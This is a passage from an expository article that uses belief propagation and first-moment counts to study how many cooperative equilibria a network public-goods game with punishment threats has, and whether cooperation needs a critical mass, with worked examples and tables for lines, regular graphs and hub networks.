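She either defects or needs Ben, and the two possibilities count equally. Ben's message to Cleo depends only on what he receives from Ann. That message is 1/2, so Q(0) and Q(1) are both 1/2, and

μ(Ben→Cleo) = (1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/2) = 1/3.

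The line is symmetric, so Cleo's message to Ben is also 1/3. Ben's message to Ann depends on Cleo's message to him, which gives Q(0) = 2/3 and Q(1) = 1/3, so his message is (2/3)/(5/3) = 2/5. By symmetry, Dan's message to Cleo is 1/2 and Cleo's message to Dan is 2/5.

We could work out these messages in order because the ones sent by the players at the ends do not depend on any others. A computer usually starts with arbitrary values for all the messages and updates them all repeatedly until they stop changing, at which point they form a fixed point. Salez (2011), in *The cavity method for counting spanning subgraphs subject to local constraints*, proves that a finite tree has only one fixed point, that the iteration reaches it from any starting values, and that it gives the exact probabilities. The iteration needs at most as many rounds as the tree's diameter, which is three for this line.

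### From messages to a count

To find the probability that player i cooperates, we put her back among all her neighbours. Let R(n) be the probability that exactly n of them need her, now leaving nobody out. She cooperates if γ of them do and defects if none does, so

P(i cooperates) = R(γ) / [R(0) + R(γ)].

Ben receives the messages 1/2 from Ann and 1/3 from Cleo, so R(0) = 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 and R(1) = 1/3 + 1/6 = 1/2. He cooperates with probability (1/2)/(5/6) = 3/5, which is correct because he cooperates in three of the five equilibria.

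A similar formula gives the probability that a link is active. Either both players need each other or neither does, so the probability is

μ(i→j)μ(j→i) / [μ(i→j)μ(j→i) + (1 − μ(i→j))(1 − μ(j→i))].

For the link between Ben and Cleo it is (1/9)/(1/9 + 4/9) = 1/5. They are a pair in one equilibrium out of five.

The number of equilibria comes from the denominators of these two formulas. Call them zᵢ for a player and zᵢⱼ for a link. Pretti and Weigt use the relation

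ln(number of equilibria) = Σ ln zᵢ − Σ ln zᵢⱼ,

where the first sum runs over players and the second over links. Every link contributes to the terms of the players at both its ends, and subtracting the link terms corrects for this. In the line, z is 1 for Ann and Dan and 5/6 for Ben and Cleo. It is 1/2 for each of the two outer links and 5/9 for the middle one. The number of equilibria is therefore

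(5/6 × 5/6) / (1/2 × 5/9 × 1/2) = 5.

The entropy is the logarithm of the number of equilibria divided by the number of players, here s = (ln 5)/4 ≈ 0.402. Entropy is a convenient measure because the number of equilibria usually grows exponentially with the size of the network. A network of N players with entropy s has roughly e^(sN) equilibria.

The same updates work on a network with loops, but the answer is then approximate. If we restore the link between Ann and Cleo, the messages converge to values that give 3 + √10 ≈ 6.16 equilibria instead of six. The error arises because Ann and Ben are now linked to each other as well as to Cleo, so their messages to her are not independent. In a large random graph, most loops are long, and such errors matter much less.

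When γ is 2 or more, nobody on a tree can cooperate, and the updates reproduce this result. Players at the ends send 0, the zeros spread inwards until every message is 0, and the formula gives a single equilibrium. Setting all messages to 0 also solves the equations on a network with loops, so the iteration has to start from other values to find equilibria with cooperation, and it may still return to 0.

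### Favouring more or fewer cooperators

To count the equilibria with a particular density of cooperators, Dall'Asta and colleagues multiply the weight of each equilibrium by e^(−ε) for every cooperator in it. A positive ε favours equilibria with few cooperators, a negative ε favours those with many, and ε = 0 gives all equilibria the same weight, as before.

In the update equation, the factor appears in both situations in which i cooperates:

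μ(i→j) = e^(−ε)Q(γ − 1) / [Q(0) + e^(−ε)Q(γ − 1) + e^(−ε)Q(γ)].

It multiplies R(γ) in the same way in the formula for the probability that i cooperates. The density ρ is the average of these probabilities over all players.

Changing ε changes which equilibria contribute most to the total. There are about e^(Ns(ρ)) equilibria with density ρ, and each has weight e^(−εNρ). In a large network, nearly all of the total comes from equilibria at the density where their number times their weight is largest. The node terms minus the link terms, divided by N, then give s(ρ) − ερ at that density instead of s. Adding ερ recovers the entropy. Repeating the calculation for many values of ε traces out the curve s(ρ). *Coordination problems on networks revisited* (Dall'Asta, 2021) applies the same procedure, with the opposite sign for ε, to games in which players want to match their neighbours.

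A population of 4,000 players arranged in 1,000 separate lines of four shows how this works. With w = e^(−ε), the total weight of the five equilibria on one line is 1 + 3w² + w⁴. At ε = −1 its logarithm divided by four is 1.088, and the average density is 0.845. The entropy at that density is therefore 1.088 − 0.845 ≈ 0.244. Other values of ε give the rest of the curve:

| ε | Density ρ | Entropy s(ρ) |
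|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.974 | 0.066 |
| −1 | 0.845 | 0.244 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.402 |
| 1 | 0.155 | 0.244 |
| 2 | 0.026 | 0.066 |

The curve peaks at ε = 0, where no density is favoured. It is symmetric here because a line has one equilibrium with no cooperators and one in which everybody cooperates, but most networks lack this symmetry.

Players in different positions send different messages. An infinitely large random graph has too many links to compute these messages one by one, so belief propagation solves for their distribution over the whole graph. Pretti and Weigt represented this distribution by a pool of about a million messages, each a number. Each step draws a random number of neighbours, picks that many messages from the pool, computes a new message from them and replaces an old message with it. After enough steps, the distribution in the pool stops changing. If all players have the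 same degree and the same cost, every message can have the same value, and a single equation replaces the pool.

### What the count includes

Because the variables are on the links, belief propagation counts two equilibria separately if they have the same cooperators but different threats, like the two pairings in a ring of four. At a cost of 0.6, this ring has seven equilibria but only six sets of cooperators. A thousand such rings have 7¹⁰⁰⁰ equilibria and 6¹⁰⁰⁰ sets of cooperators, which correspond to entropies of 0.486 and 0.448.

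The difference is greatest when everyone cooperates. There is then only one set of cooperators, so any entropy above zero comes entirely from different patterns of threats. Dall'Asta and colleagues find positive entropy at a density of 1 on random graphs where everyone has four neighbours, for costs up to 2. These equilibria would look identical as long as nobody defected. The entropy therefore measures how many ways cooperation can be sustained, and gives only an upper limit on how many different groups could cooperate.

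Dall'Asta and colleagues use the word "typical" in two ways. A property of a network is typical if almost every large random graph of a given kind has it. An equilibrium is typical if its density is at the peak of s(ρ), where equilibria are most numerous. In a large population, nearly all equilibria have a density close to this value. Of the roughly 10⁶⁹⁹ equilibria on the thousand lines, about 95 per cent have a density between 0.48 and 0.52.

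That does not mean players will probably end up there. The total payoff on a line of four is highest when everyone cooperates, at 3.6 per round. If only Ben and Cleo cooperate, the total is 2.8, but Ann and Dan prefer this because each gets 1 without contributing, compared with 0.4 when everyone cooperates. Which equilibrium the players reach would depend on how they bargain, learn or respond to each other. The count leaves this out and weights all five equilibria equally.

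Dall'Asta points out that physicists have long debated the same issue for granular materials such as sand. Treating all stable arrangements of grains as equally likely has been useful, but it doesn't account for how many starting positions lead to each one. In his coordination games, full coordination is always possible for the usual range of preferences, yet players who learn from experience can get stuck in one of a huge number of poorly coordinated equilibria.

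The most numerous equilibria are sometimes also the easiest to reach. In *Statistical Mechanics of maximal independent sets*, Dall'Asta, Pin and Ramezanpour (2009) studied a game in which a player contributes to a public good only if no neighbour does. Simple algorithms quickly found equilibria near the peak of the entropy curve, but equilibria with unusually many or few contributors were hard to find. But these algorithms build an equilibrium directly, and the game has no threats of punishment, so the result is only suggestive for repeated cooperation.

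### The replica-symmetric assumption

On a random graph, the calculation depends on the replica-symmetric assumption that, in an equilibrium picked at random, the behaviour of distant players tells us almost nothing about a given player's behaviour. Her neighbours may be connected by a long route through the network, but if influence fades along that route, they are nearly independent once she is removed, which justifies multiplying their messages.

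The assumption can fail if the equilibria fall into separate groups that differ across the whole network. Observing distant players would then reveal which group the equilibrium belongs to, and so something about the player in question. A single set of messages would average over groups that need to be treated separately. In the usual case where the assumption holds, the messages also converge to the same fixed point from any starting values on a typical large graph, according to *Interacting Copies of Random Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (2025).

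With γ = 1, the iteration converges on any finite network. Salez proves that there is a single fixed point, which the iteration always reaches, if the network is finite and its constraints meet certain conditions. One condition is that the permitted numbers of active links have no gaps. This holds for γ = 1 at any value of ε, because the permitted numbers are zero and one. It fails for γ = 2, where zero and two are permitted but one is not, and for every higher γ.

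The update has many fixed points when γ is 2 or more. Each collaborative equilibrium gives one, in which the messages along its active links are 1 and all others are 0. A cooperator then receives exactly γ ones, and the update returns the same values. Dall'Asta and colleagues state this for all collaborative equilibria, but it fails for γ = 1, because a player whose other neighbours do not need her sends 1/2 at ε = 0. A fixed point made up of 0s and 1s describes only one equilibrium, so it cannot be used to count the others. Counting requires a different fixed point, with messages between 0 and 1, and Dall'Asta and colleagues report that the iteration converges to it.

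In *Constraint satisfaction problems with isolated solutions are hard*, Zdeborová and Mézard (2008) found the same situation in a class of problems they call "locked", where moving from one solution to another requires changing the variables around at least one closed loop together. Random starting values always led to the same intermediate fixed point, and they argue that its entropy is exact. Collaborative equilibria with γ of 2 or more are locked in this sense. However, the cases they worked out exclude the solution in which every variable is 0, which here is universal defection. Their results therefore support the count for collaborative equilibria but do not prove it.

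If the messages keep changing, the count may be unreliable. Dall'Asta and colleagues observed that their equations were not stable at every value of ε, and they acknowledge that the replica-symmetric assumption is not always strictly correct. Since each ε corresponds to a density, some parts of an entropy curve may be less reliable than others. The evidence is best for the peak, at ε = 0, where Pretti and Weigt found that small disturbances to the messages died out quickly on Erdős–Rényi graphs with γ of 3 or more. They also looked for a solution with the equilibria divided into groups and did not find one.

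*Statistical physics approach to graphical games* (Ramezanpour, Realpe-Gomez and Zecchina, 2011) also uses belief propagation, for other games in which each player's payoff depends on their own action and those of their neighbours. The constraint is that each player's action must be the best response to their neighbours' actions. A message has to describe the actions of both players on a link, whereas in a collaborative equilibrium a yes or no is enough.

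They first drew every payoff at random and found that large games of this kind had no equilibria in which each player chooses a definite action, not even approximate ones worth considering. They then picked an arbitrary action for each player and swapped payoffs where necessary to make that combination an equilibrium. This also created exponentially many other equilibria. One reason is that two neighbouring players can sometimes both switch actions without giving anyone a reason to deviate, and a large network has many such pairs far enough apart to switch independently.

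Ramezanpour and colleagues used a weight similar to ε, but theirs favoured equilibria with a high total payoff. Without it, the messages converged and typical equilibria were easy to find. Above a critical weight, the messages stopped converging. The team took this as a sign that the best equilibria were organised in a more complicated way than the replica-symmetric assumption allows.

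## When does cooperation need a critical mass?

At a cost of 0.6, two linked players can cooperate while everyone else in the network defects. At a cost of 2.5, each cooperator needs three punishers, and each of those needs three as well. The smallest group that meets this condition is four players who are all linked to one another, which large random networks rarely contain. Dall'Asta and colleagues concluded that cooperation at this cost requires a critical mass, a minimum fraction of the population that must cooperate for any cooperation to be an equilibrium. They put this fraction at about 80 per cent for random regular graphs in which everyone has four neighbours.

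On these graphs, the belief propagation equations reduce to formulas short enough to check by hand. The calculation below uses only the published equations. It shows that a critical mass exists, but it doesn't support the figure of 80 per cent.

### One equation for the whole network

In a random regular graph every player has K neighbours, and we can look for a solution in which all messages have the same value μ. It helps to work with the odds r = μ/(1 − μ), and to write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k items out of n. A player has K − 1 neighbours besides the one to whom she is sending a message. The probability that exactly n of them need her is

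Q(n) = C(K−1, n) μⁿ(1 − μ)^(K−1−n) = (1 − μ)^(K−1) C(K−1, n) rⁿ.

The message is the probability that she needs the remaining neighbour, so r is the weight of that situation divided by the weight of the two others, in which she defects or already has enough punishers. The common factor (1 − μ)^(K−1) cancels:

r = e^(−ε) C(K−1, γ−1) r^(γ−1) / [1 + e^(−ε) C(K−1, γ) r^γ].

One solution for γ of 2 or more is r = 0, universal defection. To find the others, we multiply by the denominator, divide by r and rearrange:

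**e^ε = C(K−1, γ−1) r^(γ−2) − C(K−1, γ) r^γ.**

The simplest way to use the equation is to choose r and find the corresponding ε. Dall'Asta and colleagues instead write it as a formula for μ when γ = 2 and as a cubic equation in μ when γ = 3. Substituting r = μ/(1 − μ) gives exactly their expressions.

The density follows from counting active links. A link is active with probability μ²/[μ² + (1 − μ)²] = r²/(1 + r²), and the network has KN/2 links. Each of the ρN cooperators has γ active links, and two cooperators share each one, so there must be γρN/2 of them. Setting the two counts equal gives

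**ρ = (K/γ) · r²/(1 + r²).**

For the entropy we need the denominators zᵢ and zᵢⱼ from the formula that Pretti and Weigt use. Here zᵢ = (1 − μ)^K [1 + e^(−ε) C(K, γ) r^γ] and zᵢⱼ = (1 − μ)²(1 + r²). There are K/2 links per player, so the powers of (1 − μ) cancel once more. Adding ερ to correct for the weighting leaves

**s = ln[1 + e^(−ε) C(K, γ) r^γ] − (K/2) ln(1 + r²) + ερ.**

### Why a higher cost goes with more cooperators

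With K = 4 and ε = 0, all equilibria count equally, and the first equation becomes

- 1 = 1/r − 3r for γ = 1,
- 1 = 3 − 3r² for γ = 2,
- 1 = 3r − r³ for γ = 3.

The middle case is the simplest, with r² = 2/3. A share (2/3)/(5/3) = 0.4 of the links is therefore active, and the density is 2 × 0.4 = 0.8. The entropy is ln 5 − 2 ln(5/3) = ln 1.8, or about 0.588. For γ = 3 there are two positive solutions, r ≈ 0.347 and r ≈ 1.532. The smaller gives a negative entropy, which would mean far less than one equilibrium, so the typical equilibria correspond to the larger.

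| Punishers γ | Cost X | r | Message μ | Active links | Density ρ | Entropy s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 1 | 0.434 | 0.303 | 16% | 0.635 | 0.661 |
| 2 | above 1, up to 2 | 0.816 | 0.449 | 40% | 0.800 | 0.588 |
| 3 | above 2, up to 3 | 1.532 | 0.605 | 70% | 0.935 | 0.317 |

In a typical equilibrium, a higher cost of cooperation goes with more cooperators. Dall'Asta and colleagues call this apparently counterintuitive and explain that the more a player could save by defecting, the more cooperating neighbours she needs as punishers to deter her. This doesn't quite explain why cooperators fill the network, since cooperators who need three punishers each could in principle form many small, tight groups with defectors in between. But a random network has almost no tight groups, so a cooperator's three punishers need other punishers, mostly further away, and the need for cooperators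 spreads through the network.

The number of equilibria also falls. For a thousand players, the entropies correspond to roughly 10²⁸⁷ equilibria with one punisher, 10²⁵⁵ with two and 10¹³⁸ with three. Most of the fall occurs because there are fewer ways to choose who defects. There are about 10²⁸³ ways to pick 635 cooperators from a thousand players, but only about 10¹⁰³ ways to pick 935. Some choices give no equilibrium and others give many, because different threats can support the same cooperators, but these two effects nearly cancel.

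The average payoff falls as the share of cooperators, ρ, rises, because the cost X rises too. Each cooperator gives 1 to each of four neighbours and pays X, so the average payoff over the whole population is ρ(4 − X). This is 2.16 at a cost of 0.6, 2.00 at 1.5 and 1.40 at 2.5. The table does not show that people will cooperate more when cooperation costs more, since players need not reach the most numerous equilibria.

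In the extreme case, the cost is between 3 and 4 and every cooperator needs all four neighbours as punishers. A single defector then rules out cooperation by her neighbours, by their neighbours and so on, so in a connected network either everybody cooperates or nobody does. The formulas also have a solution at ε = 0 with a density of one half, but its negative entropy (−0.69) rules it out. Dall'Asta and colleagues also find this solution and discard it for the same reason.

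### Pairs and loops can exist at any density

Whether a few players can cooperate on their own depends on how often small structures occur by chance. A group of n players with γ punishers each needs γn/2 links among its members. In a population of N there are on the order of Nⁿ ways to choose the group, and the probability that any particular link exists is proportional to 1/N. The average number of such groups is therefore proportional to

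N^(n − γn/2).

For γ = 1 the exponent is positive, and small groups are common. A network of N players with four neighbours each has 2N linked pairs. For γ = 2 the exponent is zero, and such a network has 4.5 triangles on average, whatever its size. Longer loops are more common. The average number of loops through L players is about 3^L/(2L), which is about 2,950 for loops of ten. For γ = 3 the exponent is negative. The average number of groups of four players who are all linked to one another is about 3.4/N², so only about three in a million networks of a thousand players contain one.

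An equilibrium with pairs or loops can therefore start small and grow piece by piece. Dall'Asta and colleagues describe how to reach any density by adding or removing separate pairs, or separate loops whose typical length grows only with the logarithm of N.

The formulas agree. For γ = 1, e^ε = 1/r − 3r. As r rises from 0 to 1/√3, the right-hand side falls steadily from infinity to 0, while the density rises from 0 to 1. Every ε has exactly one solution, and every density appears once. For γ = 2, e^ε = 3 − 3r², and eliminating r gives

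ρ = (6 − 2e^ε)/(6 − e^ε).

The density is 0.8 at ε = 0 and 0.17 at ε = 1, and it reaches 0 at ε = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Beyond that point only universal defection remains. Physicists call the transition continuous because the density goes to 0 without a jump.

Marinari, Monasson and Semerjian tested this kind of calculation for loops in *An algorithm for counting circuits*. They listed every loop in 200,000 Erdős–Rényi graphs of 60 players and 200,000 of 116, with an average of two neighbours per player. Extrapolated to very large networks, the results agreed with the predicted entropy. They also applied the algorithm to a map of the Internet with 14,291 nodes and 33,666 links. They estimated that the most common loop length is 1,555 links, with about 10⁷²⁹ loops of that length, and that the longest loops have about 2,710 links. If the nodes were players with a cost between 1 and 2, each of these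 loops would be a collaborative equilibrium. The longest would include only about a fifth of the nodes, so high densities, rather than low ones, may be impossible on a network where nodes have very unequal numbers of links.

### Three punishers and a sudden end

For γ = 3 and K = 4, the equation is

e^ε = 3r − r³.

The right-hand side does not change steadily in one direction. It rises from 0 at r = 0 to a maximum of 2 at r = 1, then falls back to 0 at r = √3. Each ε below ln 2 ≈ 0.693 therefore has two cooperative solutions, one on each side of r = 1. They meet when ε = ln 2, and for any larger ε there is none. At the meeting point the density is

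ρ = (4/3) × 1/(1 + 1) = 2/3.

Only solutions with r above 1 are stable, meaning that repeated updates return to them after a small disturbance. The update r → 3r²/(e^ε + r³) multiplies a small relative change in r by 2 − 3r³/(e^ε + r³) at each step. At a solution, e^ε + r³ = 3r, so this factor is 2 − r². Its absolute value is below 1 when r is between 1 and √3, exactly 1 at r = 1, and above 1 for smaller r.

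The outcome therefore depends on the starting values. At ε = 0, a message that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.600, then 0.607, and settles at 0.605. A message that starts at 0.2 falls to 0.156, then 0.092, then 0.030, and the iteration ends at universal defection.

If we gradually raise ε to favour fewer cooperators, the density falls smoothly to 2/3 and then drops to 0 in one step. This is the discontinuous transition that Dall'Asta and colleagues report. The table follows the formulas down to this point and then along the unstable solution:

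| Density ρ | r | ε | Entropy s | |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.000 | 1.732 | → −∞ | 0.262 | everyone cooperates |
| 0.935 | 1.532 | 0 | 0.317 | most numerous equilibria |
| 0.889 | 1.414 | 0.347 | 0.308 | same total weight as universal defection |
| 0.805 | 1.234 | 0.600 | 0.266 | |
| 0.667 | 1.000 | 0.693 | 0.174 | end of the stable solution |
| 0.500 | 0.775 | 0.620 | 0.063 | unstable solution |
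| 0.389 | 0.641 | 0.507 | 0.000 | unstable solution |
| 0.144 | 0.347 | 0 | −0.073 | unstable solution |

The third row marks the value of ε above which universal defection outweighs all the cooperative equilibria together, although these still exist in enormous numbers. Universal defection has no cooperators, so its weight is always 1. The cooperative equilibria at density ρ have a total weight of about e^(N(s − ερ)), which is greater than 1 only if s exceeds ερ. At ε = ½ ln 2, where the density is 8/9, s and ερ are equal.

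### Where could the figure of 0.8 come from?

Dall'Asta and colleagues state that for γ = 3, universal defection is the only equilibrium with a density below about 0.8. But the formulas don't give a cutoff at this density. The solution is stable there, and the entropy is 0.263, which means about 10¹¹⁴ equilibria for a thousand players. At a density of 2/3 there are still about 10⁷⁵.

The figure of 0.8 may come from the spacing of a numerical scan. The density falls slowly at first and then very steeply as ε approaches ln 2. It is 0.805 at ε = 0.60, 0.767 at 0.65 and 0.696 at 0.69. Someone who raised ε in steps of 0.1 would find cooperation with a density of about 0.80 at ε = 0.6 and none at ε = 0.7. The starting values could have a similar effect, because at ε = 0.6 any uniform starting message below 0.427 leads to universal defection even though a stable cooperative solution exists. Both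 explanations are conjecture, but the equations do not support 0.8 as the minimum.

The minimum density may be lower than 2/3, which is the lowest density the method can reach by varying ε. Equilibria could exist at lower densities without dominating the total weight at any value of ε.

### Counting the equilibria of an average network

A different calculation, which does not use belief propagation, sets a limit by averaging the number of equilibria over all random regular graphs. This average is called the first-moment or annealed count.

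Give each player K half-links and build the network by joining half-links at random in pairs. A few players may end up with a double link, but this makes no difference to the result in a large network. An equilibrium with density ρ then requires three things:

1. We choose which ρN players cooperate. The logarithm of the number of choices, divided by N, is H(ρ), where H(x) = −x ln x − (1 − x) ln(1 − x).
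2. Each cooperator chooses γ of her K half-links for her mutual threats. This adds ρ ln C(K, γ).
3. The random pairing must join chosen half-links only to other chosen ones. They make up a share a = γρ/K of all half-links, and the logarithm of the probability, again divided by N, is −(K/2) H(a).

The entropy of the average count is the sum:

**s₁(ρ) = H(ρ) + ρ ln C(K, γ) − (K/2) H(γρ/K).**

At γ = 3, K = 4 and a density of 0.2, the three terms are 0.500, 0.277 and −0.845, so s₁ = −0.068. For a thousand players, the average number of equilibria at this density is about 10⁻²⁹. Because each network has a whole number of equilibria, at most about one network in 10²⁹ has any. At a density of 0.5, the terms are 0.693, 0.693 and −1.323, so s₁ = 0.063.

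The sum is negative at every density between 0 and 0.389 and positive above that. So in every equilibrium on almost every large random regular graph with four neighbours per player, either nobody cooperates or at least about 39 per cent of the players do. The critical mass is therefore at least 0.389.

The formula also shows why low and high costs give different results. At very small densities, s₁ is approximately (γ/2 − 1)ρ ln ρ plus a term proportional to ρ. Since ln ρ is negative, the first term is positive for γ = 1 and negative for γ = 3. For γ = 2 it is zero, which leaves ρ ln 3, a positive number. The same exponents appear in the count of small groups. For γ = 3, when few players cooperate, the number of ways to choose them is too small to make up for how unlikely the links they need are. At higher densities it is large enough, because a chosen half-link is then much more likely to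 meet another chosen one.

*The first k-regular subgraph is large* (2013) supports the same picture with a proof for networks that grow by one random link at a time. When γ is 3 or more, the first γ-regular subgraph to appear cannot be small. It contains at least a fixed share of the γ-core, the largest subgraph in which every player has at least γ neighbours. The share of the population that must cooperate still depends on the network. On Erdős–Rényi graphs, for example, the first large subgraphs that Pretti and Weigt found for γ = 3 contained about 24 per cent of the players.

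### Between 39 and 67 per cent

The average number of equilibria can rule equilibria out, but it cannot show that typical networks have any, because a few exceptional networks with a vast number of equilibria could raise the average. Zdeborová and Mézard note that the entropy of the average is therefore only an upper bound on the typical entropy.

On regular graphs, however, the two seem to coincide. Eliminating r and ε from the belief-propagation formulas gives exactly s₁(ρ) for every K and γ. Zdeborová and Mézard found this agreement for pairs in *The number of matchings in random graphs*. Marinari and colleagues found it for loops, where it reproduces a rigorous result by Hans Garmo. They explain that the number of loops varies too little between regular graphs for exceptional graphs to matter.

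There is also a proof for γ = 3 at a density of 1. If everyone has four neighbours and cooperates with three punishers, each player has one inactive link, so the inactive links divide the population into pairs. Each way of pairing every player with a neighbour therefore gives one equilibrium. In 1986, Béla Bollobás and Brendan McKay calculated the average number of such pairings and the average of its square. With four neighbours per player, their formulas imply that the number varies between networks by about 9 per cent of its mean. The entropy is ½ ln(27/16) ≈ 0.262, the value in the first row of the table.

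The results between 0.389 and 2/3 are less certain, because belief propagation is unstable there if we hold ε fixed. A related problem suggests that this instability need not rule out equilibria. In *Entropy Inflection and Invisible Low-Energy States*, Xu, Yeung and colleagues (2018) looked for the smallest group in which every member has at least half of her neighbours inside the group. If everyone has five neighbours, each member needs at least three of them in the group.

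As in the calculation above, they found no solution beyond a certain weight, about 0.987, where the density was 0.378. The entropy was still positive there, and when they fixed the density instead of the weight, they could follow the solution down to a density of 0.107. The entropy curve bends the other way below 0.378, so a search that varies only the weight misses the smaller groups. In the γ = 3 table, the same bend occurs at a density of 2/3, where ε reaches its maximum.

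Xu and colleagues then constructed such groups. Simulated annealing, a standard search method that here raises the weight step by step, got stuck at a density of about 0.187 in a network of 10,000 players. An algorithm that held the density near its predicted minimum found groups with an average density of 0.126 in 50 networks of that size. Their condition is easier to meet than the one for collaborative equilibria, because members may have more than the required number of neighbours in the group. The example shows that a scan can end far above the true minimum density, but it doesn't prove that this happens for γ = 3.

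Fixing the density rules out a uniform change in all messages, but random disturbances could still grow. A change in one message causes a change (2 − r²)/3 times as large in each of the next three, so the sum of the squared changes is multiplied by (2 − r²)²/3 at each step. This factor is below 1 at every density above 0.28, so the disturbances shrink. The replica-symmetric assumption therefore passes this test at all densities where the entropy is positive. Zdeborová and Mézard also apply the test to pairs.

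With four neighbours per player, the critical mass is thus at least 0.389. The stable solution can probably be trusted, and if so, the critical mass is at most 2/3. The behaviour of the formulas at fixed density suggests that it is close to 0.389. The critical mass also shrinks rapidly as players have more neighbours. With ten each, the average count rules out only densities below about 0.007.

### Critical mass in theories of collective action

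Sociologists were familiar with the idea of a critical mass long before it appeared in this model. In 1965, the economist Mancur Olson argued that rational people in large groups will not contribute to a common goal unless each is rewarded for contributing or punished for not contributing. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass*, responded that collective action usually depends on a subset of people who behave differently from the rest. Centola (2013) summarises the argument as saying that collective action reinforces itself, because early contributions give others more incentive to contribute and so produce a bandwagon effect.

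Dall'Asta and colleagues relate the theory to their own result. As they interpret it, a large enough group can overcome free-riding by coordinating simultaneously, even when contributing alone is very disadvantageous. Their model produces such a minimum group size without assuming that anyone has a threshold for joining in.

The resemblance is only partial. Oliver and Marwell complain in *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?* (2001) that many readers had reduced their work to a theory of thresholds. For them, the critical mass was a group of unusually interested or resourceful people, and what it achieved depended on the production function, which relates total contributions to the amount of the common good. If the function is accelerating, each contribution adds more than the one before. The first contributors then bear the start-up costs and make it worthwhile for others to join.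 If it is decelerating, the first contributions add the most, and early contributors provide the good while everyone else free-rides. Only the accelerating case has the kind of threshold those readers had in mind.

In the local contribution game, every contribution is worth 1 to each neighbour, however many others contribute, so the function does not accelerate. On a regular graph with equal costs, everyone is also equally interested and resourceful. The minimum arises because threats must be credible, and a random network has few small groups where they are. This minimum limits which arrangements can last, whereas Oliver and Marwell mostly studied how collective action starts.

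Crossing the minimum also does not draw in the remaining players. In a typical equilibrium with three punishers and a cost of 2.5, the 6.5 per cent who defect have an average of 3.13 cooperating neighbours and bear no cost. Cooperators average 3.78, but only 1.28 after subtracting the cost. The defectors have no reason to join, because no cooperator has made her contribution depend on theirs. This is closer to Oliver and Marwell's decelerating case, in which some provide the good and others free-ride.

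The closest match is what Oliver and Marwell call contractual solutions, in which people agree to contribute on condition that the others do too. Oliver and Marwell did not think such agreements would arise on their own. In their models, an organiser bears the cost of contacting people and bringing them together. On a random network of a thousand players with four neighbours each, an organiser who wanted cooperation at a cost of 2.5 would have to sign up at least 389 players at once, chosen so that each had exactly three punishers among the others.

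## Which networks support more cooperation?

In most social networks, unlike in a random regular graph, some people have more neighbours than others. Dall'Asta and colleagues repeated their count on several uneven networks to see which ones favour cooperation. For most of these calculations they used the proportional cost X = xk, so a player with k neighbours needs xk punishers, rounded up.

"More cooperation" could mean that cooperative equilibria exist at all, that there are many of them, or that the typical one contains many cooperators. A change that improves one of these can worsen another, even in a network of six players.

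### A hub and five spokes

Suppose one player, the hub, has five neighbours, the spokes, who are linked only to the hub. At x = 0.3 the hub's cost is 1.5, so it needs two punishers, while a spoke's cost is 0.3, so it needs one. The hub and any two spokes can therefore cooperate, which gives ten cooperative equilibria. In each, the hub earns 2 − 1.5 = 0.5 per round, the two cooperating spokes earn 0.7 each, and the other three earn 1 each without contributing.

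The three excluded spokes cannot join the cooperation. If all five spokes cooperated, the hub would earn 3.5, but it would keep cooperating even if one spoke stopped, so no spoke would have a reason to cooperate.

The table shows how the equilibria change with x. The last two columns give the share of all equilibria, including universal defection, in which the hub or a particular spoke cooperates.

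| Cost per neighbour x | Punishers the hub needs | Cooperative equilibria | Cooperators in each | Hub cooperates | A given spoke cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.2 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 5 in 6 | 1 in 6 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 10 in 11 | 4 in 11 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 10 in 11 | 6 in 11 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 in 6 | 4 in 6 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 1 in 2 | 1 in 2 |

Cooperation is possible at every cost up to 1 per neighbour. The number of cooperators rises steadily with the cost, while the number of equilibria rises and then falls. For most costs, the hub is more likely to cooperate than a spoke, because every cooperative equilibrium must include the hub.

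### More neighbours on average

To isolate the effect of the average degree, Dall'Asta and colleagues varied the average number of neighbours in Erdős–Rényi graphs and found the typical equilibria at costs x = 0.1 and x = 0.5. At both costs, a higher average degree gave a higher typical density of cooperators and a higher entropy.

The formulas for random regular graphs show a similar pattern and give exact numbers:

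| Neighbours K | γ at x = 0.1 | Density | Entropy | γ at x = 0.5 | Density | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.553 | 0.481 | 1 | 0.553 | 0.481 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.635 | 0.661 | 2 | 0.800 | 0.588 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.682 | 0.785 | 3 | 0.944 | 0.969 |
| 8 | 1 | 0.715 | 0.880 | 4 | 0.985 | 1.491 |

At x = 0.1, a player with up to ten neighbours needs only one punisher, and each extra neighbour is another who could be that punisher. At x = 0.5, a player needs half of her neighbours to be punishers, but the number of ways to choose them rises from 2 with two neighbours to 6 with four, 20 with six and 70 with eight.

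Most of the extra equilibria at x = 0.5 differ only in who threatens whom. When each player has eight neighbours, 98.5 per cent of players cooperate in a typical equilibrium, so the choice of who defects accounts for at most 0.078 of the total entropy of 1.491. Dense networks therefore have many equilibria with almost the same group of cooperators.

In Erdős–Rényi graphs, isolated players also help explain the trend. At an average degree of 2, about 13.5 per cent of players have no neighbours and so nobody to cooperate with, compared with 1.8 per cent at an average degree of 4.

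Sparse networks often seem better for cooperation in models where players imitate successful neighbours. Dall'Asta and colleagues reach a different conclusion because their players need specific neighbours as punishers, and players in a sparse network have fewer neighbours who could fill that role.

### Why cooperation disappears near x = 0.79

Dall'Asta and colleagues found that on Erdős–Rényi graphs with an average degree of 4, the entropy is negative at every density once the cost per neighbour, x, exceeds about 0.79. They took this to mean that the only possible equilibria above this value are universal defection and, at x = 1, universal cooperation.

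A rough calculation shows how this can happen. When x is between 0.75 and 0.8, a player with up to four neighbours can cooperate only if all of them are punishers, while a player with five neighbours needs only four punishers. Above 0.8, she needs all five.

This small change affects the whole network. Suppose we follow a random link and count the other links of the player at its end, counting zero if she has more than four neighbours. The average is 0.95. Because this is less than 1, chains of players who need all their neighbours eventually end. If we also count the links of players with five neighbours, the average rises to 1.73, and such chains form a large cluster that runs through the whole network. The players in this cluster must then either all cooperate or all defect.

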